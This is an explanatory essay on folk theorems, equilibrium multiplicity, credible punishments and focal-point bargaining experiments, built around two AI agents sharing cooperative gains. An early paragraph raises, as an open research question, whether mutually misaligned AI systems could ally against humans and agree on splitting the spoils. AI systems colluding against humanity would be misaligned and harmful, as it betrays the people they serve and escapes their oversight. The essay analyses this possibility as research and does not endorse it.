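# Equilibrium multiplicity in folk theorems and disputes over dividing gains among AI agents

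## Repeated games, threats and shares

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people, firms or machines decide. In a repeated game, the same players face the same situation again and again. Each player can respond to what the others did earlier, so two players who would cheat each other in a single meeting may cooperate over many. Folk theorems, so called because game theorists knew the first of them in the 1950s before anyone had published it, show that patient players can sustain many different outcomes in this way, some very unequal. Two players may therefore both want to cooperate and still disagree about who should gain more.

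Two AI systems, A and B, have different goals but can both do better by working together than by working against each other. They could work together in several ways, but A and B would benefit most from different ones. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two companies that separately train systems to negotiate on their behalf and then deploy them without coordinating.

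The same structure comes up in a debate about misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend and would reject. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), it is uncertain whether the goals of superintelligent systems will conflict with human ones. If they do conflict, *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* notes that systems misaligned with humanity are probably also misaligned with one another. It is then an open question whether they could agree on how to divide any gains from acting together against humans.

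### A single round

Suppose that in each round A and B simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect, with no binding contract. Cooperating might mean sharing useful data with the other system, and defecting might mean taking the other's data while withholding one's own. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. A higher number means a better outcome for that system's own goal.

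| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation usually get the credit for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they persuaded two colleagues in early 1950 to play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row. Game theorists call a single round of such a repeated game the stage game.

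If A and B meet only once, both should defect. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. A can work this out without knowing B's payoffs. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the stage game, since under mutual cooperation either player could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting, and when only one player defects, the other could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too.

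A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player when the player responds as well as possible. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, imagines the other players choosing their strategies solely to punish one victim, who protects himself as well as he can. In this game, B can hurt A most by defecting. A's best reply is to defect too, so A's minmax payoff is 1. However B plays when the game is repeated, A can secure an average of at least 1 by defecting every time.

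The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs that the players receive if they reach no agreement. Here, if A and B defect when they have no deal, it is 1 each, the same as their minmax payoffs. The two can differ because the minmax payoff depends on the worst that others could do, while the disagreement point depends on what would actually happen without a deal.

The surplus is what the players gain together by agreeing, beyond what they get without agreement. Mutual cooperation yields 6 in total and mutual defection 2, so the surplus is 4. Adding the numbers up like this assumes that a unit of payoff for A is comparable with a unit for B, which is not obvious when the two have different goals. (The dilemma itself needs no such assumption, because each player compares only its own payoffs.)

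The Pareto frontier consists of the outcomes in which no player can gain without another losing. Mutual cooperation lies on it, and so do the two lopsided outcomes, in which one player gets 5 and the other gets 0. An outcome can therefore be efficient and still leave one side with nothing. Mutual defection does not lie on the frontier, because both players would gain by moving to mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each.

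### Repetition and the threat of permanent defection

Suppose A and B now play the stage game repeatedly. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. With δ at 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.7 now, and the same payoff a round later is worth 2.43. A patient player has δ near 1. The arithmetic is the same if δ is the probability that there will be another round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash made this point in written comments on a draft of Flood's report.

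It matters that the players do not know in advance which round will be the last. If A and B knew they would play exactly 20 rounds, both would defect in the twentieth, because no later round would be left for punishment. But then nothing done in the nineteenth could affect the twentieth, so both would defect in the nineteenth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The same happens if the end is uncertain but the players know a date by which the game must have stopped. Rasmusen contrasts that case with a constant chance of ending after each round, where the expected number of remaining rounds never changes and there is no last round to reason back from.

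When a game has no known last round, a threat can sustain cooperation. In the simplest such strategy, called grim trigger, a player cooperates in the first round, keeps cooperating as long as both players always have, and defects forever after either player defects. In their course slides *Discounted Repeated Games*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham work out when this succeeds with the payoffs above.

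The calculation needs one formula. A payoff of 1 in every round is worth z = 1 + δ + δ² + … in total. Multiplying by δ gives the same sum without its first term, so z − δz = 1 and z = 1/(1 − δ). If B plays grim trigger, A can therefore expect:

- from cooperating forever, 3/(1 − δ)
- from defecting now, 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which is 5 once and then 1 in every later round

Defecting gains A 2 points today and costs A 2 points in every round after that. The later losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. A does at least as well by cooperating when that figure is no smaller than 2, which means when

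δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

So A and B must care about the next round at least half as much as about this one. The numerator is the one-time gain from defecting, and the denominator is the difference between a lone defector's payoff and the payoff from mutual defection. A larger payoff for a lone defector raises the threshold, to 7/9 if the payoff were 10 instead of 5.

A threat deters only if the player who makes it would carry it out. Once someone has defected, each player under grim trigger expects the other to defect in every later round. Cooperating against a defector yields 0 instead of 1, so each player does best by carrying out the punishment. The pair of strategies is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means it is a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those in which a player has defected.

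A small change to grim trigger can remove that property. Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, examines a variant in which each player punishes only the other player's defections. Suppose B defects once while A cooperates. In the next round A defects to punish B, but B's own rule requires B to cooperate, because A had not defected before then. B would ignore the rule, since following it yields 0 and ignoring it yields 1. Grim trigger avoids the problem because a player who has defected also expects to go on defecting.

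Punishment need not last forever, either. Slantchev shows that in a game with the same ratio of gain from defecting to loss from punishment, two rounds of mutual defection followed by a return to cooperation are enough to deter defection if δ is at least about 0.62. One round is never enough, because a loss of 2 in the next round always counts for less than a gain of 2 now.

### Finding, choosing and enforcing

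Two players who could gain from cooperating have three separate tasks. They must find an outcome that both prefer to disagreement, choose one if there are several, and enforce that choice so that neither cheats when it could gain by doing so.

In the running example, finding is trivial, because anyone can see that 3 each beats 1 each, and grim trigger takes care of enforcing. Choosing is still open, although mutual cooperation in every round is the arrangement that comes to mind first. Suppose instead that B cooperates in every round, while A cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones. Over a long stretch A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. This arrangement also lies on the Pareto frontier, and B still gets more than the 1 it would get from permanent defection. If both players are patient enough, the same threat can enforce this arrangement or its mirror image, with 4 for B and 1.5 for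 A. Repetition therefore helps a great deal with enforcement, but a threat that works for all of these arrangements gives A and B no reason to pick one over another, which is what they disagree about in a dispute over shares.

The political scientist James Fearon made a similar distinction about relations between states. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) argues that governments usually face a coordination problem followed by a prisoner's dilemma, whereas earlier scholars had tended to ask which of the two a given international problem was. Governments can always write an arms or trade treaty in many ways, so they first bargain over which version to adopt, and only then does the repeated prisoner's dilemma of keeping to it begin. A long future makes a treaty easier to enforce, but it also gives governments more reason to hold out for good terms, because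 they will live with them for longer.

Work on human societies divides the problem in much the same way. The game theorist Ken Binmore holds that lasting social conventions must be equilibria of a society's repeated game, and that competition between groups favours the efficient ones. In his account, which *Contractualist Moral Cognition* summarises, fairness norms then select among the conventions that are both stable and efficient. Lehmann, Powers and van Schaik (2022), in *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies*, also regard selection among equilibria as the fundamental problem that remains once repetition has made cooperation possible, and point out that even efficient outcomes can be very unequal.

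### Coordination with and without a conflict of interest

Stastny and colleagues use two small games to show how players choose when they have no temptation to cheat. In the first, a pure coordination game, A and B each pick plan X or plan Y and get something only if they pick the same one.

| | B picks X | B picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A picks X** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A picks Y** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

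Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, and neither player cares which one occurs. Without communication, they could still fail to match, but a single message from A ("X") would let them coordinate, and B would have no reason to doubt or resent it.

The second game differs only in the payoffs for matching.

| | B picks X | B picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A picks X** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A picks Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

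This is a bargaining problem, meaning that there are several efficient agreements that all players prefer to no agreement but rank differently. A would like both to pick X, and B would like both to pick Y. Enforcement isn't a problem, because once they have settled on X, B would drop from 2 to 0 by switching alone. But the message that solved the first game is much less useful here, because A would announce "X" whether or not it was prepared to give way, and B knows this. If A holds to X and B holds to Y, both get nothing. Game theorists call this miscoordination, which means that each player follows its part of a different equilibrium.

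Because this game is symmetric, A and B could choose between X and Y by tossing a coin that both can see, which would give each of them 2.5 on average. Symmetry can create a focal point, an outcome on which players converge because it stands out to all of them. Stastny and colleagues are more worried about games without symmetry. If the payoffs were 4 and 1 for X, and 2 and 2 for Y, X would have the larger total and Y would have the equal split. Each player could then defend its favourite on principle, and two companies could reasonably train their systems on opposite principles.

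Fearon notes in a footnote that, according to the folk theorems, almost any game that mixes common and conflicting interests can become a bargaining problem in this basic sense if the players repeat it forever. This includes the prisoner's dilemma that A and B began with, even though it has one equilibrium and one obvious way to cooperate when played only once.

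## How the folk theorem produces many equilibria

The prisoner's dilemma between A and B has a single equilibrium if they meet once, but many if they meet indefinitely and are patient. The folk theorem describes the region of payoffs that these equilibria can produce. Payoffs are feasible if some mixture of the outcomes in the table produces them on average. For example, splitting the rounds evenly between (3, 3) and (5, 0) yields (4, 1.5). A player's average payoff is 1 − δ times the discounted total of its payoffs, so a payoff of 3 in every round averages 3 for any δ.

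Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, state the classical version. For any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than its minmax payoff, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with exactly those average payoffs if δ is close enough to 1. No equilibrium can give a player less than its minmax payoff, because the player could switch to the reply that secures it. The theorem therefore covers almost every payoff that patient players could get in equilibrium.

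The proof generalises grim trigger. Everyone follows a path of play that yields the target payoffs, and if someone deviates, the others hold that player to its minmax payoff forever. Suppose a player gets v in every round on the path, could get at most b in one round by deviating, and has a minmax payoff of m. Deviating brings b once and m from then on, so the player does at least as well by staying on the path when v ≥ (1 − δ)b + δm, which rearranges to

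δ ≥ (b − v)/(b − m).

With v = 3, b = 5 and m = 1, this gives the threshold of 1/2 for mutual cooperation. As v falls towards m, the threshold rises towards 1, because a player who would lose almost nothing from punishment has to be extremely patient for the threat to deter them.

Fudenberg and Maskin also let players base their moves on a shared random signal, such as a public coin toss, so that they can achieve any mixture of outcomes exactly. Without such a signal, players can alternate between outcomes to get as close to that mixture as they like.

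### The payoffs open to A and B

On a graph of A's average payoff against B's, the feasible payoffs fill a four-sided figure whose corners are the payoffs in the table's four cells. Removing the points that give either player less than 1 leaves a kite with corners at (1, 1), (4.33, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4.33). The kite covers two thirds of the original figure, and every point inside it is an equilibrium payoff if A and B are patient enough.

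The efficient outcomes lie on the two outer edges of the kite, which run from about (1, 4.33) through equal cooperation at (3, 3) to about (4.33, 1). The last point results when B always cooperates and A defects unpunished in two of every three rounds. A then averages (3 + 5 + 5)/3, or about 4.33, and B averages (3 + 0 + 0)/3, or 1. B would also get 1 from permanent mutual defection, so A takes the whole gain from cooperating. The theorem excludes this exact point, but it allows equilibria in which B's average is arbitrarily close to 1.

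The outcome moves towards A's end as A and B replace rounds of mutual cooperation with rounds in which only A defects. With each replacement, A gains 2 and B loses 3. The combined payoff falls from 6 to 5.33 along this edge, though all of it lies on the Pareto frontier.

### An unequal path, worked through

Suppose A and B use grim trigger to enforce the arrangement in which both cooperate in odd rounds and only A defects in even rounds, which gives A an average payoff of 4 and B an average of 1.5.

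B could deviate in two kinds of round. In an even round, B is supposed to cooperate and get 0. If B defects, it gets 1 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 1/(1 − δ). If it complies, it gets 0 now and 3 in every second round starting with the next, which is worth 3δ/(1 − δ²). So B complies if δ is at least 1/2.

The odd rounds are harder, although they are the ones in which B does well. B can turn a payoff of 3 into 5 by defecting, and what it gives up is a future in which it would have got 0 in the very next round. It complies when

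3/(1 − δ²) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ² and collecting terms gives 4δ² − δ − 2 ≥ 0, which holds when δ is at least (1 + √33)/8, or about 0.84. When δ is 0.9, B gets 15.8 from complying and 14 from defecting. When δ is 0.8, B gets 8.3 from complying and 9 from defecting, so B defects and the arrangement fails.

A needs little patience to keep to the arrangement. It has no reason to cooperate in the even rounds, and in the odd rounds it forgoes the extra 2 from defecting as long as δ is at least about 0.37. Whether the arrangement holds therefore depends on the patience of B, who gains less from it.

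The same calculation gives a threshold for other schedules. Averages are for very patient players.

| Schedule, with B always cooperating | A's average | B's average | δ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always cooperates | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| A defects in every second round | 4 | 1.5 | 0.84 |
| A defects in the second, fourth and fifth of every five rounds | 4.2 | 1.2 | 0.94 |
| A defects in the second and third of every three rounds | 4.33 | 1 | none below 1 is enough |

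A different threat would not lower these numbers, because permanent mutual defection already holds a deviator to its minmax payoff. Patience therefore enlarges the set of divisions that the players can sustain. At δ = 0.8, A could not hold B to the alternating schedule, so B could ignore a demand for it. At δ = 0.9, that schedule is stable, and so is the mirror-image schedule that B could demand. Fearon argued that a long future makes good treaty terms more valuable. Here it also makes more lopsided terms enforceable, so the parties have more possible divisions to disagree about.

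### Making the punishment credible

The idea behind the theorem is older than its proofs. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy valuable future agreements, but game theorists did not yet have the tools to state this precisely. The classical theorem made the idea precise, but it guarantees only a Nash equilibrium, which may rest on threats that nobody would want to carry out.

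Robert Aumann's Nobel lecture, *War and Peace* (2005), illustrates the weakness with a game about dividing gains. Each year, Rowena chooses between an even division, which gives her and Colin 10 each, and a greedy one, which gives her 100 and him 1. At the same time, Colin decides whether to accept the division or cancel it, which leaves both with nothing. If they play for only one year, Rowena chooses the greedy division and Colin accepts. If they play every year, Colin can threaten to cancel forever after the first greedy division. This threat deters Rowena if δ is at least (100 − 10)/(100 − 0) = 0.9. But once Rowena has been greedy, Colin would lose 1 every year by cancelling, so he would rather not carry out the threat.

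One remedy is to threaten only what the players would do anyway. In Friedman's (1971) version of the theorem, from *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, players respond to any deviation by reverting permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. No one gains by departing from that equilibrium, so the result is subgame-perfect. However, the threat supports only outcomes that everyone prefers to the stage-game equilibrium. For A and B, this limit rules out nothing that a harsher threat could support, since mutual defection is both the stage game's equilibrium and the worst that either can do to the other. The threat is useless to Colin, because the stage-game equilibrium is the greedy division, and Rowena would gladly revert to it.

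In the 1970s, Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and independently Ariel Rubinstein, found a different remedy. The players punish a deviator just long enough to cancel the gain from deviating, and anyone who fails to punish becomes the next target. If Colin lets Rowena off, Rowena punishes Colin by dividing greedily, and so on. Their proofs assumed players who do not discount the future. Fudenberg and Maskin show that these threats can fail when players do discount it. In their example, a punisher gets −2 in each round of punishment while the victim gets 0, so it takes the threat of a longer punishment to make the punisher act, and a still longer one to make anyone carry out that threat. The punishments eventually depend on rounds so distant that players discount them too heavily for the threats to work.

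Fudenberg and Maskin avoid the escalation when there are two players. After any deviation, both players hold each other to their minmax payoffs for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original path. If either deviates during the punishment, the punishment starts again. In Aumann's game, Rowena divides greedily and Colin cancels during the punishment, so both get nothing. With δ at 0.99, ten such years are enough to deter Rowena. Colin keeps cancelling because accepting would bring him 1 for that year but delay the return to 10 a year. The equal division is now sustained by threats that both players would carry out, and the same method works for every feasible division that gives both players more than their minmax payoffs.

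### Three or more players

With three players, both the method and the theorem can fail. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a game in which three players each pick one of two options, and each gets 1 if all three picks match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by picking different options. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game gives any player less than 1/4, however patient the players are.

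Whatever probabilities the three players put on the first option, at least two of them choose the same option with probability at least 1/2. If the remaining player also chooses that option, all three match with probability at least 1/4. Let a be the lowest average payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. Some player can always secure an expected payoff of at least 1/4 this round and at least a afterwards, so a ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δa, which gives a ≥ 1/4. The obstacle to lower payoffs is that the three players always get the same payoff, so punishing one punishes them all and the punishers can't be compensated.

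Fudenberg and Maskin rule such games out with a full-dimensionality condition. The set of feasible payoffs above the minmax levels must have as many dimensions as there are players, which means that it is possible to raise or lower one player's payoff without moving the others' in lockstep. Under this condition the theorem holds for any number of players, with subgame-perfect equilibria. The proof uses a strategy with these phases:

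1. Everyone follows the target path.
2. If some player deviates, the others hold that player to its minmax payoff long enough to wipe out the gain.
3. Afterwards everyone moves to a new path that gives each punisher a small bonus, ε per round, which the deviator does not get.

A player who deviates in phase 2 or 3 becomes the new target, and play returns to the start of phase 2. Punishing may lower a player's payoff, but only for a limited number of rounds, while a punisher who shirks loses the bonus in every round from then on. For δ close enough to 1, the bonus outweighs any fixed loss from punishing.

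Later work relaxed the condition. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1996) brings together versions in which complications arise only if two players have equivalent utilities, meaning that one player's payoff is a rising linear function of the other's. Such players rank all outcomes the same way and have no shares to fight over, so the exception doesn't help with disputes over shares. Requiring threats to be credible doesn't narrow the possibilities much either. Fudenberg and Maskin's follow-up, *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* (1990), gives conditions under which Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria yield identical payoffs once δ passes some level below 1.

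### What remains to predict

Aumann sums up the theorem as "Repetition Enables Cooperation", but he uses a broad definition of a cooperative outcome, which includes any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself alone. Permanent mutual defection between A and B qualifies, because each gets 1 and neither can guarantee itself more. It is also an equilibrium of the repeated game at every value of δ, because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the stage game, and repeating a stage-game equilibrium in every round is always an equilibrium of the repeated game.

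Many less extreme paths also waste the surplus. A and B could cooperate in odd rounds and defect in even ones, for an average of 2 each. They could also take turns exploiting each other, each getting 5 in one round and 0 in the next, for an average of 2.5. Both do worse than under steady cooperation, yet this path needs a δ of only 1/4, because the player whose turn it is to get 0 can gain just 1 by defecting and would forfeit the 5 due next round. The same threat can sustain efficient and wasteful paths equally well. The folk theorem doesn't require players to leave a wasteful equilibrium, though players who can talk might agree to do so, an idea that theories of renegotiation try to make precise.

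The range of equilibrium behaviour is even wider than the range of average payoffs. *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 1992) shows that any sequence of moves an observer might see over a finite number of rounds is the start of some subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided the players are patient enough and the game satisfies a condition such as full dimensionality. The players follow the sequence because complying leads to a good equilibrium afterwards, while any deviation leads to a bad one for the player who deviated.

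This allows long stretches in which one player does worse than its minmax payoff. Game Theory 101's *Repeated Games and the Prediction Problem* gives the example of a player who cooperates against a defector for many rounds because mutual cooperation will follow. With A and B's payoffs, B will accept n rounds of this if 3δⁿ is at least 1, which means up to 10 rounds at δ = 0.9 and up to 109 at δ = 0.99. Someone who watched the first hundred rounds would see A exploit B every time, and could not tell whether B was irrational or was following an equilibrium in which mutual cooperation would soon begin.

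An equilibrium analysis that is compatible with every observation predicts very little. Rasmusen concludes that a modeller who finds a convenient equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game must also explain why players would reach that one rather than another. In the dispute between A and B, the theorem rules out average payoffs below 1, which neither would accept, and above 4.33, which neither can reach. It does not determine where the payoffs will fall between those limits, which is most of what A and B care about.

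### Games with a known end

The theorem as stated needs a game without a known last round, because reasoning back from such a round leaves A and B with only mutual defection. Whether a fixed end date also removes the multiplicity in other games depends on the stage game.

Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved a folk theorem for games repeated a known and sufficiently large number of times. As they restate it in their later synthesis, the theorem requires each player to have at least two different equilibrium payoffs in the stage game. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't meet this condition, but the game in which A and B choose between plans X and Y does, because A gets 3 if both pick X and 2 if both pick Y, while B gets 2 and 3, respectively.

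When a single round has two equilibria, players can use the choice between them as a threat even at the end of the game. Suppose A and B know when their X-or-Y game will stop. If both have behaved as agreed, they alternate between X and Y in the closing rounds. If A has deviated, they play only Y, and if B has deviated, only X. Each of these endings is an equilibrium through the last round, and a deviator gets 4 instead of 5 for every two closing rounds. With enough closing rounds, this loss exceeds anything a player could gain by deviating earlier. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, later weakened the condition to one that is both necessary and sufficient. A game with a known deadline therefore still has many equilibria if each round is itself a bargaining problem.

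An infinite horizon is not always enough, either. Benoît and Krishna construct a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 0, and the discount factor falls over time towards 1/2. By the formula above, steady cooperation needs a δ of at least (x − 2)/x, where x is the payoff of a lone defector. If x is 4, the threshold is 1/2, which the discount factor never drops below, and the full range of equilibria survives. If x is 5, the threshold is 3/5, so cooperation must eventually break down. Players anticipate this and do not cooperate even at the start, though the game never ends. In Benoît and Krishna's view, the length of the game matters less than whether its later part contains alternatives good and bad enough to keep players from deviating.

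Slight doubt about the other player can also restore the multiplicity in long games with a known end. Fudenberg and Maskin suppose each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is "crazy", meaning that they follow some fixed rule regardless of payoffs. The rule might be to keep to a certain path as long as everyone else does and to defect otherwise. A sane player then has reason to keep to the path until close to the end, to avoid setting off the defection. By changing which path the crazy type follows, Fudenberg and Maskin can support any division in the kite, at least approximately, while keeping the chance of craziness as small as they like. So even over twenty thousand rounds of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, players could settle on 4 for A and 1.5 for B, or the opposite, depending on which rule they suspect each other of following.

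### Whether players can compute an equilibrium

Another objection is that equilibria can be hard to find. With two players, the folk theorem makes this easy, because one can choose a target and work out the punishments, which together give the strategies. Michael Littman and Peter Stone turned this idea into an efficient algorithm. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2008) shows that the approach fails in general with three or more players.

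They first show that the punishments themselves can be hard to compute. Finding a minmax payoff in a three-player game is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also solve a large family of other difficult problems. Their proof builds a game from the problem of colouring a network's points with three colours so that no two connected points match. Two players jointly try to hold down a third player's payoff, and how low they can push it depends on whether such a colouring exists. According to *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026), this difficulty kept Littman and Stone's method from extending to games with more players.

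Looking for equilibria that do not use minmax punishments does not avoid this difficulty in general, as Borgs and colleagues show by adding a spectator to any two-player game. In each round the spectator names one of the players and an alternative move, and collects from that player whatever the player would have gained by making it. All payments cancel out, and each of the three can guarantee itself 0. The spectator profits unless the two players are in a Nash equilibrium of the original game, so they can avoid losing only by playing such an equilibrium in every round. Anyone who could efficiently find an equilibrium of the repeated three-player game could therefore also find one for every one-shot two-player game. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is complete for PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but that computer scientists believe no efficient method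 can solve in general.

The spectator game is an odd model for a dispute over gains because it has no gains to divide. Every player's equilibrium payoff is 0, the same as its minmax payoff. Borgs and colleagues note that a small change to the game would create some surplus, but their argument works only if that surplus is tiny.

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept the proof by Borgs and colleagues but dispute what it implies. They argue that if computational difficulty matters, it is because real players have limited computing power, and in that case players who might deviate are limited too. Borgs and colleagues let a deviator use any strategy, however hard to compute, and gave the players no private memory. Halpern and colleagues model every player as a program that runs in a reasonable time and can remember things from earlier rounds.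 They also assume the existence of secure public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secrets over an open channel.

With these changes, an approximate equilibrium is easy to find for any fixed number of players. Everyone repeats a fixed sequence of moves. If one player deviates, the others use their next moves to send each other encrypted messages until they share a secret random number, which they then use to coordinate their punishments. The deviator sees every move but cannot predict the next one. This secret coordination makes the problem tractable because the best coordinated punishment, unlike the best uncoordinated one, is quick to calculate. Halpern and colleagues extend the method to credible threats by limiting how long punishments last and changing the encryption keys often. Ordinary cases may not need these techniques. According to *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated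 Games with Restarts* (2024), the problem with three or more players can often be solved quickly in practice.

For software agents with memory, the assumptions of Halpern and colleagues are more natural, and for two agents like A and B the difficulty never arises. But their method assumes that every player already knows, before the first round, which opening sequence of moves to follow and therefore who gets how much.

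## Focal points and unequal payoffs

Players sometimes converge on the same equilibrium without ever having agreed on how to play. The economist Thomas Schelling asked a group of people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if the two could not communicate. The most common answer was noon under the clock at Grand Central, according to the American Economic Association. A library or a bar would have worked just as well if both people had chosen it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling called such outcomes focal points and argued that they also settle disputes between parties who want different things. Experimental support for focal points is strong where interests coincide but much weaker where they conflict.

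### How expectations converge

In a game where A and B each pick X or Y and get 1 each if they match, A wants to pick whatever B picks, so it has to predict B. But B is also trying to predict A, so A's prediction depends on what A thinks B expects of A, and so on without end. The payoffs cannot stop this regress, because matching on X gives the same payoffs as matching on Y.

A cue outside the payoffs, such as alphabetical order, can help A and B coordinate. X comes before Y in the alphabet, and people tend to say it first. If A notices this, expects B to notice it, and expects B to expect the same of A, then X is A's best choice. B can reason in the same way. Neither has to like X, and any other cue would work as well if each knew the other would use it. When Schelling asked people to name "heads" or "tails", with a reward for matching a partner, 31 of 44 said "heads".

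Standard game theory does not account for such cues, because renaming the options does not change the game. *Finding the key* argues that Schelling's account is still a sound theory of how rational players coordinate, but that it rests on a pragmatic philosophy rather than the deductive system that classical game theory assumes.

Schelling thought that bargainers reason in much the same way. He points out that each side would rather concede than lose the deal, and that the other side often knows it (quoted in Crawford 2013, *Behavioural Economics*). Either could therefore do better by insisting, but neither has a basis for doing so, because it would give way if the other held firm. The outcome has to be a point from which neither side expects the other to retreat.

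His best-known example concerns two army commanders who want to stop advancing without a battle. A river can become the obvious line, even if it leaves one army with much less territory. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) explains that the commander who gets less accepts the river because both sides expect it. If he proposed a line a few miles further on, the enemy would have no particular reason to expect him to hold there.

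Schelling believed that focal points still matter when the parties can talk. If negotiations have a deadline, each side must eventually make a final commitment without hearing the other's reply. At that point they are playing a game without communication, so whatever would stand out in that game should also shape the earlier talks.

### Equal splits, round numbers, precedent and turns

Some divisions stand out because of the payoffs themselves. Schelling asked 40 people to each claim part of $100 to be divided with a partner. Both partners would get nothing if their claims totaled more than $100, and 36 people claimed exactly $50. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Average offers are often 40 to 50%, according to the survey by Isoni and colleagues, and responders often reject offers below 20%. But people may offer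 half because they dislike inequality or would feel guilty about taking more, whether or not an equal split stands out. These results are therefore weak evidence about software agents that care only about their own payoffs.

Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (1992) set equal division against division in proportion to the cards each player held. Two players could earn £10 only by pooling the four aces they held between them, and each demanded a share. When both held two aces, 95% of players demanded £5. When one held three aces and the other held one, about half of each group still demanded £5. A third of the players with one ace demanded only £2.50, but just 12% of those with three aces demanded the corresponding £7.50. Another 24% of the players with three aces demanded £6, a round number between £5 and £7.50. That demand exceeds the total when the partner demands £5, even though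 it looks like a compromise. If the experimenters had paired these players at random, at least 17% of pairs would have demanded more than £10 in total.

Precedent can also make an outcome stand out. The survey cites bargaining experiments in which an equilibrium the experimenters induced early on continued to affect players' behavior.

In a repeated game, players can alternate between X and Y. If X gives A 3 and B 2, and Y gives the reverse, alternating gives each an average of about 2.5. The game's symmetry makes this an obvious arrangement, and the players only have to settle whose preferred outcome comes first. With δ at 0.9, going first raises a player's average from 2.47 to 2.53, so they have little reason to dispute the order. Alternating works less well in the asymmetric version, where X gives A 4 and B 1, and Y gives each 2. A would then average about 3 and B about 1.5. B would get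 2 if they played Y every time, so B has reason to dispute turn-taking too.

### A difference of ten cents

In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested whether a salient label still helps people coordinate when their interests diverge slightly. They paired students anonymously and asked each to choose X or Y. A pair earned money only if both chose the same letter. In the baseline version, each then got $5. In the other versions, one letter paid one player a little more and the other letter paid the partner a little more. In one of these, Player 1 got $5 and Player 2 got $6 if both chose X, and the reverse if both chose Y (*Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points is Limited"*).

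| Payoffs for a match | Players who chose X | Chance that a random pair matches |
|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

Two people choosing by coin toss would match half the time. Players matched less often than that in every version with unequal payoffs, and least often when the payoffs differed by only ten cents.

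Players made opposite mistakes at small and larger stakes. With ten cents at stake, the players X favoured chose it less often than their partners did. If both roles were equally common, the figures imply that about 27% of the favoured players chose X, compared with about 77% of the others. Many players seem to have given way because they expected their partner to choose the option that paid the partner more, and they failed to coordinate because the partner gave way too. With $1 or $5 at stake, most players on both sides chose the option that paid them more. Crawford and colleagues suggest that people reason only a few steps ahead, starting from a guess about what a naive partner would do.

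Small stakes probably don't explain the failures. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) ran similar games with payoffs between a tenth and three times the usual size. Higher stakes led more people to choose the salient label when payoffs were equal, but didn't change how often pairs matched when payoffs were unequal.

### Cues that link players to objects

Cues can still help players coordinate despite some conflict of interest if they connect each player with a particular share. *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) uses a game in which two players each have a base on a 9 × 9 board with discs worth money. Each player privately claims some of the discs. If their claims don't overlap, each earns the value of the discs they claimed. If both claim any of the same discs, both get nothing.

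The simplest games have two discs. In some, each disc lies close to one player's base, and in others the positions do not link either disc with either player. A disc's distance from a base does not affect the payoffs. The table gives the share of the available money that pairs could expect to earn.

| Values of the discs | Each disc near one base | Neutral positions |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict of interest | 84.4% | 46.7% |
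| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
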